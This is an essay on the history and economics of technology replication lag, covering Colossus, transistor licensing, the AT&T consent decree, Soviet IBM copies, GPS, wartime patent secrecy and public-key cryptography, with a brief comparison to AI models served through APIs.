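People who had worked on Colossus could not take drawings with them or tell a new employer what they had built. But they knew that a machine with well over a thousand vacuum tubes could run reliably, which many engineers doubted. In a 1972 letter to Randell, quoted by the history site THOCP, Flowers described people able "to go right ahead with their development". Newman led the Colossus group at Bletchley, then started a computer project at Manchester (ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*). Allen Coombs, who took over the Colossus project from Flowers, later helped build another computer, MOSAIC, at the Post Office.

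Secrecy therefore limited knowledge of Colossus to a small group and those who worked with them. An outsider could start from the "First Draft", but could learn from Colossus only by hiring someone who had to keep their experience with it secret. Even so, secrecy probably didn't delay British computing much. Colossus was a special-purpose machine without a stored program, and the American documents offered a better design. Williams and Kilburn, the engineers who built the Baby, had worked on radar during the war, not on Colossus.

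Engineering Research Associates built the Atlas computer for the US Navy's codebreakers in 1950, and the Navy let the firm offer a version to other customers as the ERA 1101. The company built 20 of the successor, the 1103. Customers did not need to know which codes Atlas had attacked, so the Navy could allow sales and still keep the computer's purpose secret.

### Licensing the transistor

A transistor does the same job as a vacuum tube, switching or amplifying a current, but it is much smaller, uses less power and rarely burns out. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented it in late 1947 without direct military funding, but its managers feared that the armed forces would classify it. On 23 June 1948 Bell Labs gave a group of officers the demonstration it was preparing for the press, partly to find out whether they would want it classified. The officers did not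 demand secrecy, and Bell Labs announced the transistor a week later.

A secrecy order might not have kept the transistor secret for long. After a demonstration in June 1948, William Shockley, one of the inventors, asked Harold Zahl of the Army Signal Corps whether physicists at Purdue University had already found the effect and the military had classified it top secret. Zahl said no, but that they were probably only six months away. The Army funded the Purdue group and could perhaps have kept its work secret, but it had no such control over two German physicists near Paris, who independently built a similar device that year.

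Bell Labs at first restricted who could learn how to use the transistor. In September 1951 it held a five-day symposium for some 300 people, mostly from military contractors, the armed forces and universities. Only US citizens and people the military had cleared could attend (EEJournal). They learned what transistors could do but little about how to make them. The military distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense. A second symposium, in April 1952, was for companies that had bought a patent licence. Over nine days, more than 100 people from about 40 firms learned how to manufacture transistors and toured a Pennsylvania factory that made them. The two thick volumes of notes became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook".

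Bell charged $25,000 for a transistor licence, as an advance on royalties. The royalty was 5 percent of a transistor's selling price in 1950 and 2 percent from 1953, and Bell waived it for hearing aids. Early foreign buyers included Philips of the Netherlands, Siemens and Telefunken of Germany, and Pye and English Electric of Britain.

AT&T had its own reasons to license the transistor on generous terms. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to break up the company, so charging high prices or refusing licences would have been unwise. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell Labs, also argued that AT&T would benefit from other people's improvements (Computer History Museum's *1952*).

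Bell sold the knowledge of how to make transistors along with the rights, whereas buyers of the Nene had to work out for themselves how to make its parts. Bell's instruction soon went out of date, because the 1952 course concentrated on the point-contact transistor, in which fine wires press on a crystal, and a sturdier type that Shockley had invented soon replaced it. Licensees still needed engineers of their own or engineers from Bell. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs and in 1954 produced the first commercially successful transistor. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a licence in 1953 and by 1957 had a pocket radio that went on to sell more than 1.5 million units. New firms such as Texas Instruments made 63 percent of American semiconductor sales in 1959.

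Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, tried to measure the effect of the licensing. They excluded patents whose publication had been delayed by wartime secrecy orders, and matched 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents that had the same field, year and number of earlier citations. Before 1952, inventors cited the two groups about equally often. Afterwards, outside inventors cited Bell's patents about 135 percent more than the matched ones. Most of the additional citations came from people who had not attended a symposium, so the licences seem to have had an effect separate from that of the symposium training.

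The three economists acknowledge that no patent is a perfect match for the transistor. They also could not tell whether licensing produced more inventions or the same ones earlier, though only the timing matters for replication lag.

### The 1956 consent decree

AT&T settled the government's lawsuit in January 1956. It had to license all its existing patents free of charge and later ones for reasonable royalties, and stay out of any business other than telecommunications. The settlement made 7,820 patents free to license, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired patents in the United States.

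Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied what inventors did with them. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched in the same way as in the transistor study. Their basic equation was

citations = α + β₁·Bell + β₂·Post + β₃·(Bell × Post) + ε

where citations are those a patent received from other companies in a year, Bell is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for any other, and Post is 1 for the years from 1955 to 1960 and 0 for those before. The coefficient β₃ measures the effect of the decree. It allows for any fixed difference between the two groups and for any change over time that affected both.

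The decree increased citations to Bell's patents by an estimated 0.020 per patent per year, or 17 percent above the 0.115 or so expected without it. Small and young companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, and everyone else by 6 percent. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the free licences, did not cite its patents any more than before, so it is unlikely that citations rose simply because Bell's fields had become more popular. The rise began a year before the decree, which is plausible because Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954. In 1955 Bell also began to delay its pending patents, apparently to get them past the cut-off date.

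Dropping the royalty to zero in 1956 made little further difference for the transistor patents, which anyone could already license at a standard price. Other Bell patents had required negotiation, and often the licensee had to offer patents of its own in exchange, which a small firm might not have, so access seems to have mattered more than price. The size of the effect of the 1952 licensing is less certain. Using a broader definition of transistor patents, Watzinger and colleagues estimated the increase at 52 percent, well under half the figure in the later study.

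The decree had no measurable effect in telecommunications equipment, the subject of the lawsuit. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own factory, so a rival with a free licence still had nobody to sell to. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, also found that innovation rose only outside telecommunications.

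The decree changed who had permission to use the patents. It did not end any secrecy, since anyone could already read them. A commercial owner can therefore slow imitation too, by refusing a licence or by controlling the customers. Citations have the same limitation here as in Schmid's study of military patents.

### Soviet copies of the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger model without rewriting them. Soviet planners wanted a similar family for their economy, because most Soviet computers were designed for scientists. They announced the project, called Ryad, in 1967. In 1969 five East European countries joined, and the partners apparently settled on IBM's design, according to a CIA chronology. They hoped to save time and money and to use the many programs already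 written for IBM machines.

Western export controls were supposed to make this difficult. The United States and its allies had coordinated them since 1949 through a committee called COCOM. The controls didn't stop all trade. The CIA report *Soviet RYAD Computers* describes substantial Soviet purchases of Western equipment, legal and illegal. Time magazine reported that KGB agents had evidently taken a System/360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s. The controls worked better for the most powerful machines. The US government blocked the sale of a $13 million Cyber 76, which Moscow had spent three years trying to buy, officially for weather forecasting.

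The first Ryad models went into production in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM began deliveries. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* estimates that the project was at least three years behind schedule. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, describes the machines as backward by Western and Japanese standards but technologically and economically important. More than 15,000 eventually went into use, according to *RYAD*, a forum post about the series.

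The same post calls the decision a tremendous blow to Soviet designers, who had to keep following IBM's changing design. Copying cannot start until the original exists, and by the time the copy is in production, the leader is selling something newer. IBM, for example, announced the System/370 in 1970, before Ryad machines were available. A country that wants to keep using the leader's programs then has to copy the next model too, while its own designers lose the chance to develop alternatives.

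This explains why the Soviet Union could not overtake IBM by copying it, but it does not show that computers of Soviet design would have been closer to IBM's. The Soviet Union was already far behind when it chose to copy, and its factories made poorer components. The CIA later estimated in *Soviet Computer Technology* that Soviet magnetic disks were about a decade behind and that no Soviet supercomputer would appear before 1985, nine years after the first American commercial one. Copying the System/360 cannot directly explain the delay in supercomputers, which were a different kind of machine. The difficulty with the disks, as with turbine blades, was probably in manufacturing them.

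IBM's commercial success helped the Soviet Union copy its computers, but it did not give the country better factories. It created the stock of programs that made IBM's design worth copying, and it put machines in many countries where Soviet agents could get at them.

### Military money and military secrecy

The government paid for so much of the American computer industry that it may seem a poor example of the commercial pattern. At least 19 government-funded projects produced computers between 1945 and 1955. From 1949 to 1959, federal money covered 59 percent of computer research and development at seven large companies, including IBM and General Electric. Even the IBM 650, the bestselling computer of the 1950s, depended on government orders at first. IBM went ahead with it expecting to sell 250, including 50 to the government, and eventually sold 1,800.

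Integrated circuits, or chips, which put several transistors on one piece of silicon, depended on the government even more. Jack Kilby had attended Bell's transistor course for an earlier employer before he invented a chip at Texas Instruments in 1958. The military paid for little of his research, but it was willing to buy the result. NASA chose chips from another company, Fairchild, for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. The Air Force wanted chips for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile, and by 1965 the missile programme was the largest single buyer.

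| Year | US chip sales | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% |

These military orders sped up the spread of chips by bringing prices down. Each doubling of total output cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent, so five doublings would reduce them to between a sixth and a third of the original. Civilian buyers who could not have afforded a chip in 1962 could afford one a few years later.

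Paying for a technology is different from deciding who may know about it or buy it. The Air Force could keep the details of a missile secret while Texas Instruments sold chips to computer makers. Britain paid for Colossus and kept the machine and the knowledge behind it secret, while the US Army paid for the EDVAC work and let the design circulate. If the Air Force had classified chip manufacture along with the missile, the chip companies would still have had it as their first customer, but they would have had no civilian market to grow into.

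The military required chip makers to help their rivals. It insisted on a "second source", another American company able to make an identical part, so that no weapon would depend on one factory. Firms therefore exchanged designs and enough manufacturing knowledge for the copy to match the original. This shortened the time American rivals needed to copy a chip, but did not help foreign ones. The military also gave large orders to newcomers like Texas Instruments, while European defence ministries mostly bought from established suppliers.

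As civilian sales grew, the military lost its influence over the technology. By the 1970s chips made to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they tolerated more heat and vibration. In 1980 the Pentagon started a programme to catch up, which it planned to finish in six years for a little over $200 million. The programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives.

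## GPS receivers and satellites

The US Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces, and the Air Force ran the satellites, but hundreds of millions of civilians came to use it. They need only a receiver, which many companies make and sell, but nobody could buy the satellites or their control stations. We can therefore track the spread of use and the replication lag separately within one technology.

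### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts a coded signal containing the satellite's position and the time of sending. According to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND Corporation study for the White House, the receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until it matches the one received. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, and multiplying that by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

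Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. It is actually a cheap one, and an error of a millionth of a second would make every distance wrong by 300 metres. For each satellite i, the receiver measures

ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

where ρᵢ is the apparent distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's, c is the speed of light and b is how far the receiver's clock is ahead. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. The full system has 24, in orbits that keep at least five in view from anywhere on Earth.

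A GPS receiver sends nothing to the satellites, it only receives their signals, so the Air Force doesn't know who is using the signals and pays nothing extra for each additional user.

GPS began with two codes. The civilian one is only 1,023 bits long, so a receiver can find it quickly. The military one runs for a week before it repeats, is more accurate and is harder to jam. From January 1994 the United States encrypted the military code, so only receivers with deciphering chips could use it. But most military receivers found the civilian code first and switched to the military one. Jamming the civilian signal in a war zone could therefore hinder American forces too, so Pace and colleagues urged the Pentagon to develop receivers that did not need the civilian code.

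According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers expected an accuracy of about 100 metres from the civilian code and 10 metres from the military one. The civilian code proved much more accurate than expected, so the Defense Department added Selective Availability, a deliberate error in the public signal that reduced civilian accuracy to about 100 metres.

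### From the 1983 promise to the Gulf War

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack* (Speakes, 1983) announced that President Reagan would make GPS available to civilian aircraft when it became operational in 1988. GPS did not reach initial service until December 1993.

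Civilians were part of the plan for GPS before the 1983 promise, although that promise is often treated as the moment when a secret military system became public. The Navy had already opened Transit, its earlier and cruder satellite system, to civilian ships in 1967. The 1983 statement offered airlines some assurance that they could rely on GPS. The United States added to that assurance in 1991, when it promised the civilian signal free of charge for at least ten years from 1993, and in 1992, when it promised at least six years' notice before ending the service.

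Surveyors could use GPS before the full system was in place because, unlike ships and aircraft, they did not need a position at once and could come back when enough satellites were overhead. In 1984 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration published draft standards that allowed surveyors to use GPS data. By the middle of the decade, companies were selling them equipment that did the work for between a tenth and a fifth of the usual cost. Pace and colleagues report that receiver makers used the revenue to fund research, and that this advanced the technology faster than the Defense Department could have alone.

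When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US military had few GPS receivers. It ordered about 10,000 from the Californian company Trimble and 3,000 from its competitor Magellan, and soldiers taped some of them to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels. Close to 90 percent of the GPS receivers used in the war were commercial models. American procurement rules slowed purchases so much that the Japanese government had to buy many of the receivers and donate them. Because commercial models could not read the military code, the United States switched off Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal, which it had activated only that March. It did not switch it on again until July 1991. For nearly a year, anyone with a civilian receiver, including the Iraqi army, could have used the undegraded signal.

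The Pentagon had designed GPS to give its own forces an advantage, but in the system's first big war it depended on civilian receivers, which it did not control. The civilian market had equipped American troops faster than the military's own programme. After the war, the US government freed civilian receivers from most export controls while keeping strict limits on military ones. By the mid-1990s, exports made up almost half of American manufacturers' sales.

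### Cheaper receivers and the end of Selective Availability

The cost of GPS hardware for vehicles fell by an average of 30 percent a year in the early 1990s, enough to halve the price in two years. By 1995 a hiker could buy a receiver for $300, though a surveyor's system might still cost $30,000. American manufacturers put worldwide sales at $510 million in 1993 and expected them to reach $8.5 billion in 2000. In May 2000 the White House valued the market at $8 billion, which was close to the forecast if it was counting the same products.

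Foreign manufacturers also imitated quickly, at least in receivers, which they could make without knowing how to build a satellite. Japanese firms sold about half as much GPS equipment as American ones in 1993, and they led in car navigation, partly because few Japanese streets have names. One American company licensed its technology for the Japanese car market in return for help with the quality of its production line.

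Meanwhile, users were finding a way around Selective Availability. A base station at a precisely known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference. Nearby receivers have almost the same error, so they can subtract it. Private firms sold these corrections over FM radio. The US Coast Guard was building a free network of 50 stations for ships, accurate to 1.5 metres, even though another part of the government had deliberately degraded the signal. Pace and colleagues warned that where such networks existed, a hostile state might be able, within 12 to 18 months, to field weapons that used them.

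They still advised against switching off Selective Availability until the military had shown that it could deny the signal by other means. President Clinton took a similar position in a March 1996 directive. He intended to end the practice by 2006, with yearly reviews from 2000, according to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. After the first review, the United States stopped degrading the signal at midnight on 1 May 2000.

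In his announcement, Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, promised civilians up to ten times the accuracy. The improvement depends on how one measures it:

| Measure | With Selective Availability | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Official prediction for civilian users | within 100 m | within 20 m |
| Measured at a fixed station in Kentucky (95% of readings) | within 45.0 m | within 6.3 m |

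The government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* gives the prediction, and *Data From the First Week* reports the measurements. The Kentucky figures are for one receiver in a good position, so a receiver in a car between tall buildings would have been less accurate. Still, existing receivers became more accurate overnight, without their owners having to buy anything.

It is hard to say how much this sped up adoption. There were already more than 4 million GPS users, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). In 1995, when the signal was still degraded, Japanese drivers were buying about 35,000 navigation units a month. The head of Trimble told the RAND researchers that price affected demand more than accuracy did.

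The economic evidence also points to other causes. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher et al., 2019), a study by RTI International for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated that GPS brought American businesses and consumers $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017. About 90 percent of that came after 2010, a decade after the signal improved and a quarter of a century after surveyors began to use it. GPS became valuable to most people only when they had smartphones and fast wireless networks. Half of the total came from telecommunications, where networks use the satellites' clocks to stay synchronised and have little need for positions.

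O'Connor and colleagues give a range of $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion for the total and advise treating it as a rough order of magnitude. They counted only the benefits GPS provided beyond those of older navigation and timing systems, so they found negligible benefits for shipping, which already had a good radio system called Loran. But the United States later switched Loran off because GPS had replaced it, and ships came to depend on GPS.

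### How long rivals took to build their own satellites

Three other powers now have worldwide systems: Russia's GLONASS, the European Union's Galileo and China's BeiDou.

| System | First satellite | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | February 1978 | Initial 1993, full 1995 |
| GLONASS | October 1982 | 24 satellites by early 1996, and again around 2011 |
| BeiDou | October 2000 | Asia-Pacific 2012, worldwide 2018, complete 2020 |
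| Galileo | December 2005 (test satellite) | Initial 2016, with 18 satellites |

The Soviet Union developed GLONASS in secret for its armed forces. It launched the first GLONASS satellite less than five years after the first GPS test satellite, and Russia completed the constellation only months after the US Air Force declared GPS fully operational. Commerce had little to do with this very short replication lag, because there was hardly any market for GPS when the Soviet programme began. The Soviet Union had its own rockets, atomic clocks and earlier navigation satellites, and its military wanted the same capability.

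Russia then struggled to keep the system running because the satellites did not last long and the government had no money to replace them. By 2001 fewer than ten were working. O'Connor and colleagues date the constellation's restoration to 2010, but a launch failure that December destroyed three satellites, and Russia did not have 24 in service until 2011.

GLONASS also attracted few users, even when it was complete. Moscow had offered the signal free to civil aviation in 1988, and in the 1990s it set up a public website about it. Yet Pace and colleagues found that GLONASS receivers were rare outside Russia, and noted that Russia had paid for a whole system without getting any of the commercial benefits. The White House said GPS was dominant because the United States published both the signal and the receiver specification free of charge. That policy surely helped, but by the time Russia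 made a comparable offer, manufacturers already had a working product and customers for it. Most would have seen little reason to design another receiver for a less reliable signal.

The European and Chinese systems took much longer. Galileo began service 23 years after GPS reached the same stage, and BeiDou's worldwide service came 25 years after. Europe was late mainly because it started late. European governments began planning Galileo in 1999, approved its development in 2002, and had initial service about 17 years after planning began. The United States took 20 years to reach that stage after approving the GPS programme in December 1973. Europe had the advantage of knowing that such a system worked, but there is no sign that it found the satellites unusually hard to copy.

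In 1995, Pace and colleagues at RAND explained why Europe and Japan were not building a rival to GPS. A rival system would cost from several hundred million to a few billion dollars and would have to compete with a free one. They described a company planning a satellite phone network that had considered providing its own precise time signal. The company found that this was possible but would delay the return on its investment by about a year, so it chose GPS and kept the alternative as a fallback. Pace and colleagues thought a competitor was unlikely as long as the United States kept GPS reliable and free, but would become more likely if it let the satellites deteriorate, charged users or changed the signal without consulting anyone.

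The United States did none of these things, and two competitors appeared anyway. The RAND team had also listed only Russia, Europe and Japan as able to build and launch such a system, five years before China launched its first navigation satellites. The team's economic reasoning was sound for companies but applied less well to governments, which were willing to pay for independence even if the existing service was good. The team had recognised this when it wrote about national pride and uninterrupted service.

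Europe wanted a system under civilian control and a share of the industry, and it did not want its transport to depend on a foreign military. When Clinton ended Selective Availability, Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported a rumour that the aim was "pulling the rug out from under those upstart Europeans". If that was the aim, it failed. In the fact sheet announcing the change, the White House also said it could now degrade GPS region by region. This reassured most users, who would keep their signal during a distant war, but a government that might later disagree with Washington could read it as a threat.

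The United States in turn worried about losing the ability to deny satellite navigation to an enemy. Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new American military signal, so jamming Galileo would have harmed the American signal too. The Europeans settled the dispute in 2004 by agreeing to change their plans. In 2007 the United States decided to buy its next generation of satellites without Selective Availability. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, this removed a source of uncertainty that had concerned civilian users worldwide. By then both rival programmes had satellites in orbit.

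China's motives were more military. It approved its first regional system in 1994, so the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, to which Chinese accounts often trace BeiDou, can only have strengthened an existing plan. Officers reportedly blamed an interrupted GPS signal for the loss of test missiles during the crisis, which may be true. China also joined Galileo as a paying partner in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the most sensitive parts of the project. It then went on to expand BeiDou, so a second foreign supplier was apparently not a good enough substitute for its own system.

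### GPS compared with an AI model behind an API

A GPS user is in much the same position as a company that uses a frontier model through an API. Both can build products on a service they cannot reproduce, and both rely on a provider that can change or withdraw it, as API customers saw when two AI models were withdrawn in June 2026. The provider can also keep a better version for selected customers, as the Pentagon did with the encrypted code.

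In some ways an AI developer has more control over its product than the Air Force has over the civilian GPS signal. The developer can see who its customers are, record what they ask and close a single account. GPS receivers send nothing back, so the Air Force can only degrade the signal for everyone or jam it in an area, which affects friends and enemies alike. Serving another GPS user costs nothing, while every answer from a model uses computing power that someone has to pay for. A developer therefore has to charge most of its users. The RAND team thought that charging for GPS would be one of the surest ways to encourage a rival system.

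GPS users can switch to another system more easily today than in 2000. Many devices can receive several of the four systems, so their owners might not notice if one failed. In another well-known estimate, O'Connor and colleagues found that losing GPS would cost the United States $1 billion a day, but they assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese systems would fail at the same time. The figure therefore measures dependence on satellite navigation as a whole, and dependence on GPS alone is probably smaller.

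The comparison fails for replication. The GPS signal gives a rival some help by proving that the idea works, and its published design shows what to transmit so that existing receiver makers can easily adapt their products. But recording the signal, even for decades, would not teach a rival how to make an atomic clock that survives a rocket launch or how to keep two dozen satellites synchronised. Europe and China had to develop those skills themselves or buy them elsewhere.

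An AI model's answers are more useful to an imitator than GPS signals are, because the imitator can train its own model on them, a process called distillation. Satellite navigation has no equivalent. Correction networks come closest, since they let outsiders recover accuracy that the Pentagon had deliberately removed. But those networks still needed the American satellites, whereas a distilled model keeps working after its maker loses access to the original.

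## Wartime patents and public-key cryptography: inventions kept secret

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States Patent Office issued about 11,200 wartime secrecy orders, for inventions including radar and synthetic rubber. Each order put a patent on hold and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted almost all of the orders at once, when some inventions had been secret for years and others for only a few months. This difference in timing gives a better test of how secrecy affects the spread of technology than jet engines, computers or satellites, where the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from differences in cost, difficulty and demand.

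### How the secrecy orders worked

In July 1940 Congress gave the Patent Office the power to order that inventions be kept secret, reviving a scheme from the end of the First World War. Patent examiners forwarded any application that seemed to concern national defence to staff from the armed forces and other wartime agencies for review. If any agency asked for secrecy, the Patent Office stopped examining the application and sent the applicant a standard letter. From 1941 an inventor who then disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer their work to the government and hope for payment later.

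Secrecy orders covered about one in 25 of the patent applications filed during the war, but they were concentrated in a few fields. In the peak year for each field, they covered more than 60 percent of applications in radar and in synthetic rubber and resins, and 71 percent in cryptography. Fewer than 800 orders remained in force after the release of 1945, most of them on nuclear energy.

### Comparing long secrecy with short

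The economist Daniel Gross used the release as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022; published in *Management Science* in 2023). He used government archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after the war.

Gross could not simply compare secret patents with open ones, because the reviewers had picked out the more important inventions. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as was typical for their field and year. He relied instead on filing dates. An inventor who applied in 1940 might wait five years for the order to end, while one who applied in early 1945 waited less than a year. In simplified form, the comparison is

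effect = (S₁₉₄₅ − N₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − N₁₉₄₀)

where S is the share of secret patents filed in a given year that at least one later patent cited, and N is the same share for open patents in the same technical class. Subtracting N removes whatever was unusual about the field or the year. Subtracting the 1940 gap removes the general advantage of the inventions that reviewers chose, provided they chose in the same way throughout the war.

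Across the whole sample, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. It was clear only among patents whose owners had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the government's main wartime research agency. These owners' secret patents from 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Since 86 percent of patents in this group were cited at least once, that is a relative difference of 15 percent. OSRD's contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers, which may be why their patents show no such effect.

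Secrecy seems to have held ideas back for only a few years. Patents kept secret for a long time lost citations mainly from inventions filed three or four years after them, and the gap faded among later inventions. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on work.

Stricter standards among the reviewers could also explain this result, because the secret patents of 1945 would then have been better inventions than those of 1940 and would have attracted more citations anyway. But the share of reviewed applications that they ordered secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. This suggests that standards loosened, unless examiners had begun to send them only the stronger candidates. Gross also found no similar pattern among applications that the reviewers had considered and left open. Owners did not cite their own secret patents less when the secrecy had lasted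 longer, which is consistent with secrecy reducing citations by keeping outsiders from learning about the inventions.

Gross could not identify about a quarter of the secret applications, so some secret patents must be in his comparison group, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so he also traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Stems from patents that were kept secret for a long time appeared less often in later titles. This agrees with the citation results but adds only a little support, because fewer than 100 of the stems came from secret patents.

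### Lost sales and abandoned fields

Secrecy orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical edition contained about 10 percent of the terms from patents that no one had reviewed for secrecy. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The test covers one company, and it cannot show whether customers went without or bought something similar from another firm.

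The effect on which fields firms researched lasted longer. Gross compared firms' patenting in each field before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications in that field that had received secrecy orders. The table shows how much less likely a firm was to patent in a field after the war if all its wartime applications there had become secret than if almost none had. Small firms are those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940.

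| Period | All firms | Firms without OSRD contracts | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 27 points | 40 points | 67 points |
| 1951–55 | 30 points | 38 points | 65 points |
| 1956–60 | 25 points | 26 points | 40 points |

The figures for small firms are probably too high. A firm that filed a single application during the war and had it ordered secret counts as fully affected, and some such firms may have been leaving the field anyway. Small firms with high secrecy rates were already patenting an estimated 27 points less in the late 1930s, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

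It is also hard to tell whether the firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. A firm that had lost control of one invention might well keep the next as a trade secret. Gross thinks research itself declined, because large firms would have been quicker to switch to trade secrets but were less affected. Either way, most of the harm fell on inventors who had no government customer.

### Whether the secrets stayed secret

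Gross tested whether the orders worked by counting how often new words from patent titles appeared in the full text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, the use of words from secret patents showed no unusual growth. It jumped in 1945 and stayed high for at least a decade. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of these words.

Secrecy orders were not the only cause of the earlier silence. Wartime censorship also ended in 1945, and the atomic bomb made nuclear physics front-page news regardless of what the Patent Office did. An earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), more cautiously treats the orders as one part of the period's security policies.

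Gross did not examine what German, Japanese or Soviet engineers were building, so the study does not measure how much longer foreign rivals took to replicate the inventions. A word could be missing from books even though a spy had the design or a foreign laboratory was developing the same thing independently. The orders could even help foreign companies. OSRD's contractors feared that competitors abroad would reach the world market first, and National Cash Register risked losing its British rights to one invention because the American order forbade it to pursue the application. The study therefore measures harm to American inventors, which the country may have been right to accept, but not the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

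The United States still issues secrecy orders, under a 1951 law, though far more rarely. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications. Two wartime applications for cryptographic inventions stayed secret until 2000. Gross's data don't show when outsiders arrived at a secret idea on their own, but we know this for a case in cryptography.

### Encryption without a shared secret

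Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages needed to share a secret key, and somebody had to deliver it. By the 1960s, armed forces were struggling to manage huge numbers of keys. Cryptographers assumed there was no alternative, because a receiver with no secret knowledge would be in the same position as an eavesdropper.

James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the report's author had suggested having the receiver of a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it. The receiver took part in the encryption and so needed no key from the caller.

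In January 1970 Ellis proved that text could in principle be encrypted in a similar way, but his proof used look-up tables far too large for anyone to build. According to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), GCHQ's chief mathematician had no objection in principle but could not think how to implement the idea. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem for three years without producing anything useful.

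Clifford Cocks solved the problem in November 1973. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found almost the same method in 1977, and it now carries their initials, RSA. It works like this with very small numbers:

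1. The receiver chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get N = 33.
2. The receiver also chooses e = 3, which has no factor in common with (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and publishes both N and e. This is the public key.
3. The receiver finds a number d for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Here d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. The receiver keeps d secret.
4. Someone who wants to send the number 4 works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
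5. The receiver works out 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

In general, a message M becomes C = Mᵉ mod N, and the receiver recovers it as M = Cᵈ mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. An eavesdropper can know N = 33, e = 3 and C = 31, but needs the number 20 to work out d, and therefore needs the primes 3 and 11. Anyone can factor 33, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

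In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), Cocks used N itself as the power, so the sender in this example would calculate 4³³. With these primes, the remainder happens to be 31 again. Ellis considered the two methods variants of one another.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, described a different approach in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) and simplified it that autumn. Two people start from a publicly known number x. One chooses a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number. Both get xᵃᵇ, which they can use as an ordinary key. The arithmetic again uses remainders, which makes it very hard for an eavesdropper to work out a or b.

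### The same ideas in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, without a working method. In July, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that the two had little idea how to find one. In November, Diffie and Hellman published a working method, the same key exchange that Williamson had found two years earlier.

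| Step | GCHQ | Public researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | about 6½ years |
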